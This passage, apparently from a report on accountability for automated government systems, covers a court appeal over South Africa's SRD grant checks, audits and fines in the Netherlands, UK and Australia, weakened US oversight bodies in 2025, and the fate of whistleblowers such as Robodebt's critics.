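*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the appeal judges had not ruled by 25 November. An appeal normally suspends such an order in South Africa, so applicants have gained little from winning almost two years ago. The Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026) says the Treasury has meanwhile pressed the social security agency to extend the same kind of checks to grants for children, disabled people and the elderly. The institute is one of the claimants, but its complaint shows the risk that a practice a court has found unlawful could spread during a slow appeal.

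### Auditors, regulators and compensation

Auditors can find faults that no individual claimant could prove. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies and found that six failed basic requirements, such as checking for bias or controlling access to data. Britain's audit of the Child Benefit checks traced the errors to a missing payroll check. A family that received a letter about a cancelled flight could not have discovered this.

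Auditors and ombudsmen can usually only recommend changes, and they depend on officials to answer honestly. Australia's ombudsman cleared Robodebt in 2017 after officials misled him. The later Royal Commission could compel witnesses to testify under oath, but governments rarely set up such inquiries, and often do so years after the harm.

Data protection regulators can impose fines. The Dutch authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for how it used data on the nationality of childcare benefit applicants, and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The fines went to another part of the state, not to parents. The GDPR lets people claim compensation from whoever broke the rules, but they must prove that the violation harmed them. In the United States, the Kentucky ruling on an arrest after a face search shows that an individual officer may also have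 to answer a claim.

### Weaker watchdogs in Washington

Inspectors general, who audit agencies from within, produced some of the best evidence on gunshot sensors in Chicago and gun-detecting cameras in Maryland. Federal agencies also have inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including those at the departments of Labor, Veterans Affairs, and Health and Human Services. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that he had broken the law by not giving Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons. She did not reinstate them, because he could have given notice and dismissed them again.

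In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security removed almost all the staff of its civil rights office and two ombudsman offices that handled immigration complaints, saying the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement. After advocacy groups sued, the department said it would continue the work the law requires, with far fewer people. The civil rights office would have been a natural place to complain about Mobile Fortify, which the department began using that year.

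### Officials who report faults

Most American civil servants may report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. Unlike intelligence staff, they can usually go to the press unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. If a superior retaliates, they can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and then to a board that can reverse the punishment. Trump dismissed the office's head in February 2025, and the board lacked enough members to decide cases for about six months that year.

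Protecting people who raise a warning from punishment does not oblige anyone to act on it. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, objected to Robodebt through the proper internal channels, but her department kept raising debts from averaged income until November 2019.

Officials who report wrongdoing also need evidence, which is usually in confidential files. Richard Boyle, an Australian tax official, complained internally in 2017 about the aggressive seizure of money from taxpayers' bank accounts, and later spoke to journalists. Prosecutors charged him with offences that included photographing taxpayer records and secretly recording conversations. He argued that the whistleblower law protected him, but the courts held that it covered reporting and not gathering evidence beforehand. In 2025 he pleaded guilty to four charges. The judge recorded no conviction and released him on a good-behaviour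 bond, more than seven years after his first complaint.
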